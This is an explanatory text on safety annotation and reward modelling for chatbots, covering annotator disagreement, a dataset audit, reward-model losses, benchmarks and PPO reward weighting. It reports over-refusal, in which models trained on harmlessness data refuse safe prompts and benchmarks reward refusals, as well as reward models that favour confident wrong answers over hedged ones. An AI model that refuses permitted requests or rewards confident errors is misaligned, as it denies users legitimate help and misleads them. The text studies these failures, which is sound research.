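Some annotators rush because they are given too little time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that more than half of those with a target time per task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey covers many kinds of data work, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, before removing annotators for rushing, a developer should check whether its own time targets caused it.

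### Unclear instructions and the form of the question

Annotators may not notice that instructions are unclear. In the InstructGPT survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what to do, 11 of them strongly. Yet the training annotators disagreed with each other about which reply was better more than a quarter of the time.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much agreement between annotators depends on the form of the question. They took 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harm, and gave each pair to two of 33 graduate students. The instructions deliberately asked about "quality" without defining it, and students could choose either reply or neither. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and picked opposite replies on 19%. Kappa was 0.40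 rather than lower because chance agreement with three options is well below 50%.

At another time, the same students scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred each student's preferences from those scores. A student's two answers about the same pair matched only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students' answers did. In most mismatches, the student had no preference in one format but chose a reply in the other. The student's preference reversed in about 12% of cases.

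The pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format had an overlap of only about a quarter with those that caused it in the other. Developers sometimes discard contested pairs as inherently ambiguous, but these results suggest that many would stop being contested if annotators were asked a different question, although others would take their place. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that agreement rose sharply once they removed the contested pairs, which was almost inevitable because those were the pairs with strong disagreement.

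Narrower questions probably help annotators agree. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators write one sentence about what a user was trying to achieve, then judge whether the prompt was harmful. The researchers chose prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier to label, most of them disguised in some way. Annotators still reached a kappa of 0.55 on harmful versus safe. The study had no comparison group that skipped the sentence about intent, so we can't tell how much writing it improved agreement. The annotators matched the source dataset's own labels on only 72% of prompts, so a developer who trained on the original labels would have used the opposite label for many of these difficult prompts.

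### Missing expertise

Suppose reply A to the cleaners question wrongly said that bleach was safe to mix with vinegar, a combination that releases chlorine gas. An annotator who didn't know this would see a calm, well-organised safety warning and prefer it to a refusal. Every other annotator might make the same mistake, so they could unanimously prefer a dangerous reply, and clearer instructions wouldn't fix this.

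In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of annotators said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training.

Aroyo and colleagues compared ordinary annotators with Google's trust and safety experts on 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation and a panel of five verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts labelled 30% unsafe when the crowd labelled them safe, and 4% safe when the crowd labelled them unsafe.

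Experts probably noticed some dangers that other people missed. But they also wrote the guidelines for annotators, which covered things like endorsing brands and taking sides on political topics, as well as physical harm. The 34% therefore includes both dangers the crowd missed and cases where the crowd didn't agree with, or didn't know, Google's rules.

### Differences in values

Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to study differences of opinion. They recruited a balance of age groups and of Asian, Black, Latino and white annotators, with roughly equal numbers of women and men. Each person answered 16 questions about possible harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" judgement from that person. After they removed careless annotators, every conversation had 104 judgements, compared with three to five in a typical project.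 About 60% of judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Age had the clearest effect. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a companion analysis of the DICES ratings, reports that younger annotators were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Race and ethnicity had no clear effect alone but did in combination with gender or with the severity of the harm. For example, South Asian women were more likely than white annotators to say "unsafe", and East Asian women were less likely. A developer who checked only the average for each ethnic group would have missed these differences.

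Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, used many more people and collected far fewer judgements from each. Their 1,095 participants, from the US and Germany, each rated five replies to prompts about gender. An uncensored model wrote the replies, so some were nasty. Participants rated each reply on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

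Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Toxicity was the measure closest to safety, and its ratings differed by a statistically significant amount with gender but not with age, politics or ethnicity. Conservatives rated the replies 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the scale.

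People within a group still disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. Hiring a few people from each group makes a panel more varied, but no single member's ratings can represent a whole group.

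A language model can't yet stand in for annotators from a particular demographic group, at least for images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked a small Gemma model to rate the safety of generated pictures as a member of a given group would. The model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.23 with that group's actual ratings, on a scale where 1 means an identical ordering. Without the demographic information, the correlation was almost zero.

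### What annotators are for

Whether a developer should treat disagreement as an error depends on why it asked annotators. Coyne distinguishes three models of the annotators' role.

Under **extension**, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases its own staff have no time for. If the developer thinks an annotator got a case wrong, it can overrule them. Under **evidence**, annotators know something the developer doesn't, either about the world or about what a community thinks, so it would be irrational to ignore them. Under **authority**, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when it disagrees.

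Each model leads to a different way of running the project:

| Model | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which reply fits company policy? | As error; check against the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this harmful, given what you know? | Usually as error; a majority is often enough |
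| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As the finding itself; keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be allowed to produce this? | As a political matter; settle it by a fair procedure, perhaps a vote |

Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Screening candidates for agreement with the researchers suits that purpose. Anthropic fits the evidence model better because it relied on its crowdworkers' own ideas of harm. Neither project was entirely consistent. OpenAI also asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood, which treats them as a source of independent knowledge, and Anthropic discussed hard cases with its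 crowdworkers on Slack, which would have made their judgements less independent.

The mismatch between experts and crowd in DICES means something different under each model. If a developer wants annotators to apply its own policy, the crowd got about a third of the conversations wrong. But if it wants to know what the public considers unsafe, it should use the crowd's labels, because the experts' labels reflect the views of only a few unusual members of the public.

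Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for choosing annotators who agree with the developer and then presenting their choices as the public's view. Coyne warns that this lets a company appear to share responsibility for harmful outputs while keeping control over them.

Coyne recommends evidence from knowledgeable people for facts about medication doses, and evidence about community standards for offensiveness. Coyne recommends extension for tone, since a company may decide how its product talks, and authority for political controversies. The cleaners question needs more than one of these because it involves both a question of fact, whether reply A is chemically correct, and a value judgement, whether a small risk of misuse justifies refusing everyone else. A chemist is no more entitled than anyone else to settle the value judgement.

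### What a majority vote throws away

Suppose 100 annotators judge two replies. None object to the first, but 45 call the second unsafe. A majority vote labels both replies "safe" and discards how many people objected and who they were. If most of the 45 belong to the group that the second reply insults, the developer has lost its best evidence of a problem.

A developer that has the full count of annotators' votes can set its own threshold for calling a reply unsafe. It might treat a reply as unsafe if 30% of annotators object, and use a lower threshold for subjects like suicide. In DICES this would probably have caught some of the conversations that experts called unsafe but the majority passed, while also raising more false alarms. When annotators split 55–45 between two replies, the developer could also train a reward model to predict that split instead of a certain win for the more popular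 reply.

Ali and colleagues tested how different ways of combining ratings affect the models trained on them. They used DPO to train seven open models on the toxicity ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The table gives the average change in toxicity relative to the same models before DPO, so a larger drop is better.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
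| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings for each reply | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Took the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Part of this is due to the amount of data. Each reply had about three ratings, so keeping them all gave the models roughly three times as many examples. Participants disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the replies, so requiring full agreement left only around 260. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both give at most one rating per reply, and averaging still did clearly better. Three people choosing among five options often have no majority, and when two of them agree, majority voting ignores how far the third person's rating was from theirs.

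How the ratings were combined affected toxicity more than whose ratings the models learned from. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, about half the gap between averaging the ratings and taking a majority vote.

Keeping every vote means keeping careless ones too. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that even with 104 judgements per conversation, they can't reliably separate sincere differences from mistakes. Most projects have far fewer judgements. In Anthropic's red-teaming, only the person holding the conversation chose between the replies. Disagreements between annotators are still in that data, but nobody can see them because they are spread over thousands of different pairs.

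### The audit of Anthropic's harmlessness data

A dataset can teach poor lessons even if annotators make no mistakes. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's public dataset, which other people had used to train more than 200 models. They read a random 10% of the conversations about harm, around 4,200, and judged the version that the annotator had preferred. They accepted the annotators' ideas of harm and asked only whether the model had dealt with the request acceptably:

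- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful
- 44.5% were unhelpful, because the model repeated the question, failed to understand it or produced nonsense
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse

The auditors labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so another team might get somewhat different percentages. But that team would have to read the conversations very differently to find a majority rather than 12%. The annotators were probably right in most of these cases, since a confused reply is less harmful than a racist one. The problem was that Anthropic's early models gave them poor replies to choose from.

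The attacks also ranged from prompts about violent crime to questions about what the model would write in alphabet soup or whether time flows only forwards. All of them carry equal weight in training.

Chehbouni and colleagues then used DPO to train three older models with little or no previous safety training. They tested them on XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts mixed with safe but borderline ones:

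| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 61% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 63% | 26% |

Versions trained only on the helpfulness data refused almost nothing, so the harmlessness data taught the models to refuse. It also made them claim more often that they didn't understand a question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers, compared with 0.1% for the helpfulness-only version. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals in the table may be the model imitating a chatbot that doesn't understand the question.

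Words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness half of the data, and "young" and "old" in the helpfulness half. To test the effect, the researchers used the same set of prompts about discrimination and changed only the group named. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. After the researchers removed all training prompts containing any of 50 such identity terms, its refusals fell from 34% to 23% on safe XSTest prompts and from 61% to 49% on unsafe ones, so some of the improvement came from the model refusing less overall.

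## Training a reward model on safety labels

A preference pair records which reply an annotator preferred, but reinforcement learning needs scores for replies no annotator has seen. To produce these scores, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) started Meta's reward models from saved versions of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might give high scores to invented facts.

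### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on an assumption about choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every reply a hidden score, and the chance that someone prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1. Training minimises the loss, −log P (natural logarithm), which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the annotator's choice.

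Suppose the model gives reply A, the warning about cleaners, a score of 2.0 and reply B, the one-line refusal, 0.5 (the scores here and in the worked examples below are illustrative). The gap is 1.5, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability 0.82. If the annotator prefers A, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator prefers B, which the model gave a probability of 0.18, the loss is 1.70. Each training step pushes the gap in favour of the chosen reply, with a strength proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. The push is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so pairs that the model gets wrong affect its training most.

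The formula puts all annotators on one scale, so it can't distinguish an even split between people with firm, opposite views from indifference.

Bai and colleagues checked whether the predicted probabilities matched annotators' choices on held-out pairs. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, they matched very well. A model trained on both helpfulness and harm data was slightly under-confident, meaning annotators preferred its higher-scoring reply a little more often than it predicted. Accuracy also dropped when both replies had high scores, partly because good replies are harder to tell apart.

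The basic loss treats every pair alike, however strong the preference. Meta's annotators recorded that strength, and Touvron and colleagues used this by subtracting a margin, m, from the gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

With a margin of 1, the gap of 1.5 between A and B counts as only 0.5. The loss rises from 0.20 to 0.47, and the gradient pushing the scores apart roughly doubles. The gap must reach 2.5 for the loss to fall back to 0.20.

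Meta tried two sets of margins to reflect the strength of a preference. The small margins ran from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better", and the large ones from 3 down to 0. In a test on the helpfulness model, accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margins and to 80.7% with the large ones, but overall accuracy rose by at most half a percentage point. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

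### Why the scores have no zero point

If the model added 100 to the scores of both A and B, the gap would still be 1.5 and the loss would still be 0.20. It could add a different number for each prompt without changing any prediction. Training on pairs therefore determines the differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt, but not their overall level.

This is a serious gap for safety. Suppose a second prompt asks for help with a burglary, and both replies provide it, one vaguely and the other in detail. The annotator prefers the vague reply as less harmful, and the model gives it 3.0 and the detailed one 1.5. These scores fit the annotator's choice as well as the scores for A and B fit the earlier one. But the vague burglary plan scores higher than the warning about toxic gas, and no comparison in the data contradicts this.

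Such pairs are common in both Meta's safety comparisons and the Anthropic data that Chehbouni and colleagues audited. Bai and colleagues say their models' scores are "not directly meaningful" and compare differences between scores instead.

Developers need to know which score separates safe replies from unsafe ones if they want to block unsafe replies or require that the policy's replies stay safe on average. They don't need this threshold if they only want to pick the better of two replies to the same prompt.

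Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary pairwise model on the harm rankings from their first round of data. It correctly predicted 69.5% of the annotators' preferences, but only 55.4% of their safety labels. About half the replies in that round were safe, so random guessing would have done almost as well on the labels. The scores of safe and unsafe replies overlapped so much that the researchers could not find a usable threshold between them.

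### Adding safety labels to the training

One remedy is to drop the pairs and train on single replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, describes a safety reward model trained this way. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model replies, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines, and trained the reward model to tell the two apart. For helpfulness, it trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs instead.

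The usual loss for this kind of training is −log sigmoid(r) for a safe reply and −log sigmoid(−r) for an unsafe one, where r is the reply's score. A safe reply with a score of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and an unsafe reply with the same score has a loss of 2.13. Since the loss depends on the score itself, adding 100 to every score would make the loss on unsafe replies very large. A score of zero means the model assigns equal probability to safe and unsafe.

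DeepSeek's helpfulness model scores only the final part of the output, which is meant for the user, while its safety model also scores the reasoning before it. If a model works out a recipe for poison in its reasoning and then declines to share it, only the safety model can detect the recipe.

However, labels on single replies don't show degrees of safety. Replies A, B and C to the cleaners question would all be labelled "safe", so the model isn't trained to score the warning above the scolding. Similarly, a rude joke and a bomb recipe would both be labelled "unsafe".

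Dai and colleagues kept both kinds of information. Their cost model, in which a higher score means more harm, learns from this loss for each pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(C(worse) − C(better)) − log sigmoid(s(worse) × C(worse)) − log sigmoid(s(better) × C(better))

C is the cost, and "worse" is the reply the annotator ranked as more harmful. The sign s is +1 if the annotator labelled the reply unsafe and −1 if safe. The first term is the ordinary pairwise loss. The other two are small only if unsafe replies have costs above zero and safe replies have costs below zero.

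Take D, which helps the user make the gas, and B, which refuses. The table compares two sets of costs with the same gap:

| | D costs 3, B costs 1 | D costs 1, B costs −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise term | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Label term for D (unsafe) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Label term for B (safe) | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Total loss | 1.49 | 0.75 |

The pairwise term is the same in both columns, but the label terms favour the second because the refusal's score there is on the safe side of zero.

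This addition fits the original theory. Dai and colleagues point out that each label term is itself a Bradley–Terry comparison between the real reply and an imaginary one with a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Nobody has to write the imaginary reply, because the safety label already gives the result of the comparison.

On the first round of data, the cost model got 95.6% of the safety labels right, compared with 55.4% for the pairwise model. It also ranked pairs more accurately (74.5% compared with 69.5%), so the labels seem to help the model learn the preferences too.

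The ranking accuracy of 74.5% is better than it sounds, because annotators often disagreed about which reply was safer. Their rankings matched 66.5% of the time. If they make independent mistakes at the same rate, each of them picks the safer reply about 79% of the time. Even a model that always picked the safer reply would then match a single annotator's choice only about 79% of the time.

Accuracy on safety labels fell to 84.5% in the second round and was 85.9% in the third. By the third round about 88% of the replies were safe, so if the test data had the same mix, a model that called everything safe would have scored slightly higher. High accuracy means less as unsafe replies become rare, so a developer should separately check how many of them the model identifies.

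Meta reported that adding a similar loss term for safety labels to its own safety model raised the share of unsafe replies the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. Accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. But a model that flags every reply would catch 100% of unsafe ones, so the improvement doesn't show how the model treats a safe answer to a borderline prompt.

Dai and colleagues also tried the opposite simplification, using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost during reinforcement learning. The policy's harmlessness improved much less than with the full cost model. A likely reason is that a classifier's output does little to show which of two unsafe replies is worse, so a policy that still produces unsafe replies gets little guidance on how to improve.

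*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains one model both to classify replies and to order them by how severely they break the guidelines. The model ordered pairs much more accurately than the models it was compared with. However, it was the only one explicitly trained to order replies, and most of the test pairs came from the same procedure as its training pairs. The result shows that one model can learn both to classify replies and to order them by severity, but not that the ordering would remain accurate on a different developer's data.

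### One reward model or two

A developer could avoid much of this complexity by training one reward model on all the data. Bai and colleagues tested this by training models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share about harm from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. A model trained on only one kind of data did worse than chance on the other.

A model that had learned nothing about helpfulness would score about 50% on the helpfulness pairs. A model that scores well below that must have learned something systematically wrong for those pairs, probably a preference for evasive replies. Annotators usually prefer the evasive reply when the request is for a robbery plan, but usually reject it when the request is for a cake recipe. A model trained only on the robbery pairs will keep choosing the evasive reply to cake requests too.

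Training on a mixture works if the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Bai and colleagues suggest that their mixed models may implicitly classify the prompt, then score the reply by the standard that applies. Larger models did this better. When the researchers multiplied the weight of the harm data by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion). Current reward models often have billions of parameters, so the conflict is probably less severe for them than it was for the smallest models in 2022.

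If this account is right, borderline prompts are the hardest case for a combined model. The question about cleaners mentions toxic gas, so the model may apply the standard it learned from robbery plans and score the refusal higher.

Touvron and colleagues gave much the same reason for training two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better reply. The table shows how often each of Meta's two models agreed with the annotators on safety comparisons, by the strength of the annotator's preference:

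| Annotator's rating of the chosen reply | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |

The safety model is very reliable when the difference between two replies is obvious, but it is close to guessing when the difference is slight. Annotators also agree less on similar replies, so some of the model's errors on these pairs come from inconsistent labels.

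The helpfulness model was less than two points behind overall, because Meta trained each model partly on the other's data. Half of the helpfulness model's training data came from other sources, including the safety comparisons, and 10% of the safety model's data was about helpfulness. On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model was seven points behind. These results support sharing data between the models at least as much as they support having two models. Separate scores do let the developer change how much each one counts without retraining either model.

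Meta also reported the safety model's accuracy by safety label. The model picked the reply annotators chose 94.3% of the time when only that reply was safe, 59.9% when both replies were unsafe, and 56.9% when both were safe. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy matters most on clearly different replies, which is true for keeping a model from giving out bomb recipes. But Meta's guidelines count both A and B as safe, so the choice between a useful warning and a refusal falls in the group where the model was least accurate.

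Separate helpfulness and safety models remained in use after Llama 2. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) builds its helpfulness model on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and its safety model on an 8-billion-parameter version. Experts labelled the safety pairs, which consisted of adversarial prompts and replies with harmful intent. A model trained only on these pairs can learn to spot a harmful reply, but the pairs include no examples in which refusing an innocent question is the mistake.

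### How reward models score on safety benchmarks

Reward model accuracies measured on different developers' data can't be compared, because each developer uses different prompts and guidelines. Researchers have therefore built public benchmarks, in which a reward model scores several replies to a prompt and is right if it gives the correct reply the highest score.

The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), had a safety section in which refusals had to beat dangerous or offensive text. It also tested whether reward models wrongly preferred refusals when a harmless prompt contained an alarming word. *RM-Bench* (2024) added a test of style by presenting the same replies in plainer and more elaborate versions. The table gives the accuracy of three reward models from that time on prompts that a chatbot should refuse:

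| Reward model | Correct reply is plainer | Same style | Correct reply is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 65.8% | 80.9% | 86.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 53.5% | 78.3% | 94.7% |

The InternLM model was very accurate at preferring refusals to harmful replies when the refusal was the more elaborate of the two, but little better than chance when the harmful reply was more elaborate. Much of its apparent accuracy on safety came from scoring long, well-formatted text higher.

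*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by giving the reward model four replies to choose from, so guessing scores 25%. The safety section has 450 prompts, each with one reply that declines the request and three that comply. Models on the published list of top models score between 88% and 97% on safety but below 70% at checking whether a reply followed precise instructions, so safety looks like one of the easier skills.

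These scores are less reassuring than they seem because the correct reply is always a refusal, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get full marks. The safety section can show that a model detects when a chatbot has complied with a bad request, but not that it would prefer A to B on the cleaners question. RM-Bench is better in this respect because it includes both prompts that a chatbot should answer and prompts it should refuse. Developers still use both benchmarks, along with RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, tests a new type of reward model on all three.

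The wording of a reply may also reveal whether it is correct. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in a dataset as small programs that return true or false, then tested each pattern statistically on one part of the data and again on another. They found such patterns in RewardBench 2.

In the safety section, a stock apology could be such a clue, because the correct reply always declines and chatbots tend to apologise when they refuse. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether reward models use the patterns in RewardBench 2. But a reward model that favoured replies containing "I'm sorry" might score well, and its score alone wouldn't show whether it could recognise a dangerous request.

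The answer key also contains a few outright mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing to find suspicious questions, and flags six in the safety section. In one, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The "correct" reply refuses on copyright grounds, while one of the "wrong" replies is a harmless outline of fan fiction. Six questions out of 450 would barely change a model's score, but this one rewards the kind of over-refusal that a safety benchmark should penalise.

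Reward models with high scores can also fail when their inputs change. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered the inputs of the safety questions in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 to imitate the variation seen in real use, and found a high risk of failure in nearly all the reward models it tested. RewardBench 2 exposed far more of these weaknesses than RM-Bench did. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's total risk was several times higher on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench.

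Finally, it isn't clear how much a reward model's benchmark accuracy improves the chatbot trained with it. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87), though none of the seven tests measured safety. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those with decent scores all gave similar results, except that some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different model family from the chatbot being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for successful RLHF but doesn't guarantee it.

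### What else raises the score

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict the annotators' choices, including features unrelated to safety, of which length is the best documented. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that annotators tend to prefer longer replies, including in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. On a dangerous prompt, this preference works against safety because a refusal is usually short and a harmful answer can be pages long.

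Developers try to remove the bias by balancing the data. DeepSeek, for instance, made sure the chosen and rejected replies in its helpfulness data had comparable lengths overall. But length is sometimes a sign of quality, since a good explanation may need several paragraphs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which balancing the data by length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer reply.

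*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against longer answers. The researchers tested five models, including the one ranked first on RewardBench 2, which scores 96.7% on the benchmark's safety section. For each of a set of school maths problems, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer almost three times as long. An unbiased model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not it is padded. The oldest of the five scored the correct answer higher much more often when it was padded, while several of the newer ones did so less often.

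Mathematics problems make it easy to hold correctness fixed, but they don't show how large the effect is on safety prompts. If the effect also occurs there, a reward model that penalises length could score the one-line refusal above a thorough warning about cleaners, and the developer might mistake that bias for caution.

Reward models also penalise answers that admit uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. The problem had already appeared in 2022, when Bai and colleagues tested their model on a question about how US presidential elections work. The model strongly preferred a fluent reply that gave the wrong number of electors to one that admitted not knowing the answer. For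 a question about a drug dose, the same bias would reward a confident mistake over advice to check with a pharmacist.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They compared the reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) on, for example, hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers. They used the average difference as a direction associated with hedging, and removed that component from the activations before the final layer computed the score. This worked for length, hedging and the order in which answer options appeared, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well for sycophancy, or for a tendency to favour or penalise text that resembles a particular language model's writing. Those biases don't seem to lie along a single direction.

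## Reinforcement learning against safety and helpfulness scores

A reward model's scores change a chatbot only when training uses them to update the policy. Reinforcement learning usually looks for the policy with the highest value of:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The average covers many prompts and the replies that the policy writes to them. For a single reply, the KL penalty is β times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Suppose the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write reply A, the warning about cleaners. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so with a β of 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are invented. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's replies gives the KL divergence.

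With a larger β, the same change in the policy must bring more reward to offset the penalty. Developers have often set β very low. Meta used 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2-Chat models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Anthropic used 0.001 in 2022, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually under 0.1. When two replies differ in score by 0.1, annotators would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. Anthropic suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

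Both companies used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes a reply to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished reply, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the critic, estimates what score the policy should have expected.
4. The algorithm makes the tokens of better-than-expected replies more probable and those of worse-than-expected replies less probable, with a cap on how far one step can move them.

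Meta trained each model for 200 to 400 steps with batches of 512 prompts, so each model learned from roughly 100,000 to 200,000 replies that no annotator had read. The reward model gives each reply a single score, which provides little information about which sentences were responsible for it. If a good answer ends with a pointless warning, training makes the warning more probable along with the rest of the answer.

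This procedure needs a single number for each reply. A developer with separate scores for helpfulness and harm has to combine them somehow.

### Adding the scores together

The simplest method is a weighted sum:

combined reward = helpfulness − ν × cost

The cost comes from a cost model, with safe replies below zero and unsafe ones above it. The developer picks the weight ν (the Greek letter nu) before training. The table applies three weights to replies to the cleaners question and to a request for help with a burglary:

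| Reply | Helpfulness | Cost | ν = 0.5 | ν = 1 | ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners: warning (A) | 3 | −1 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Cleaners: refusal (B) | −1 | −3 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Burglary: detailed plan | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | −5 |
| Burglary: refusal | −1 | −3 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

At a weight of 0.5, the policy gets more reward for planning the burglary than for refusing. At a weight of 3, it gets more for refusing to answer the question about cleaners than for answering it. Any weight between 0.83 and 2 produces the right behaviour on both prompts.

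That range depends on an accurate cost model. Suppose the cost model wrongly scores the warning as mildly unsafe, with a cost of 2. The warning then beats the refusal only at weights below 0.8, but the burglary refusal still wins only at weights above 0.83, so no single weight produces both results.

Dai and colleagues trained policies with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved the model less than Dai and colleagues' proposed method, which uses an adjustable weight.

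Some researchers let whoever uses the model set the weights on safety and helpfulness. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) write the weights into the prompt and train the model to follow them, so the developer of a children's app could request more caution than a chemistry department would. They found that under the best earlier method of this kind, replies written for different weights had heavily overlapping scores, so changing the weights often made little difference. Their method adds a training term that makes a reply less probable under weights other than the requested ones, and they report that this improves control.

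### Llama 2's switch

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta scored each reply for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1, and used one score or the other instead of adding them. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out an unsafe reply, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

| Reply to the cleaners question | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if untagged | Reward if tagged |
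|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, warning | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B, refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| D, helps make the gas | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the prompt isn't tagged, A easily gets the highest reward. D would have earned 0.70 for helpfulness, but its safety score is below the threshold, so it gets 0.05 instead. If Meta has tagged the prompt because it mentions toxic gas, the helpfulness scores are ignored and B gets more reward than A. Meta's guidelines favoured explanations like A, which should raise A's safety score. But Meta's safety model was unreliable at choosing between two safe replies, so the policy would not reliably get more reward for the explanation.

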